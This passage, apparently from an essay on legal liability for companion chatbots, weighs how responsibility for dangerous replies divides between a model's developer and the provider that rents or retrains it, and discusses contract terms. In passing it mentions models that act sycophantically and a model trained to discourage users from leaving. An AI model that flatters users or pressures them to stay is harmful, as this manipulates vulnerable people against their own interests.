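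The experiments on warmth suggest a way to separate the developer's contribution to the danger from the provider's. An expert could send the same 1,000 messages to the rented model with and without the provider's persona. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model gave 80 dangerous replies with the persona. If it gave 20 without it, the persona would account for most of the danger. If it gave 75 without it, the developer's training would look like the main cause. The developer could still argue that it sold a general tool and had warned customers not to use it for companionship.

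A provider that retrains a developer's model takes on more of the responsibility, because the developer can say that it did not supply the dangerous version. Developers have less control over models that anyone can download, such as GPT-J, which Chai used to build its chatbot. They cannot restore an older version on other companies' servers, as OpenAI did on its own servers, and may never learn that someone has trained their model to discourage users from leaving.

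Contracts could solve part of the problem before a court does. A provider could insist that the developer disclose its sycophancy test results, supply a setting for minors and pay a share of any judgment resulting from its training. Large developers have little reason to accept such terms from the maker of a small companion app. They would have more reason if courts held them liable for defects in their training regardless of their contracts.
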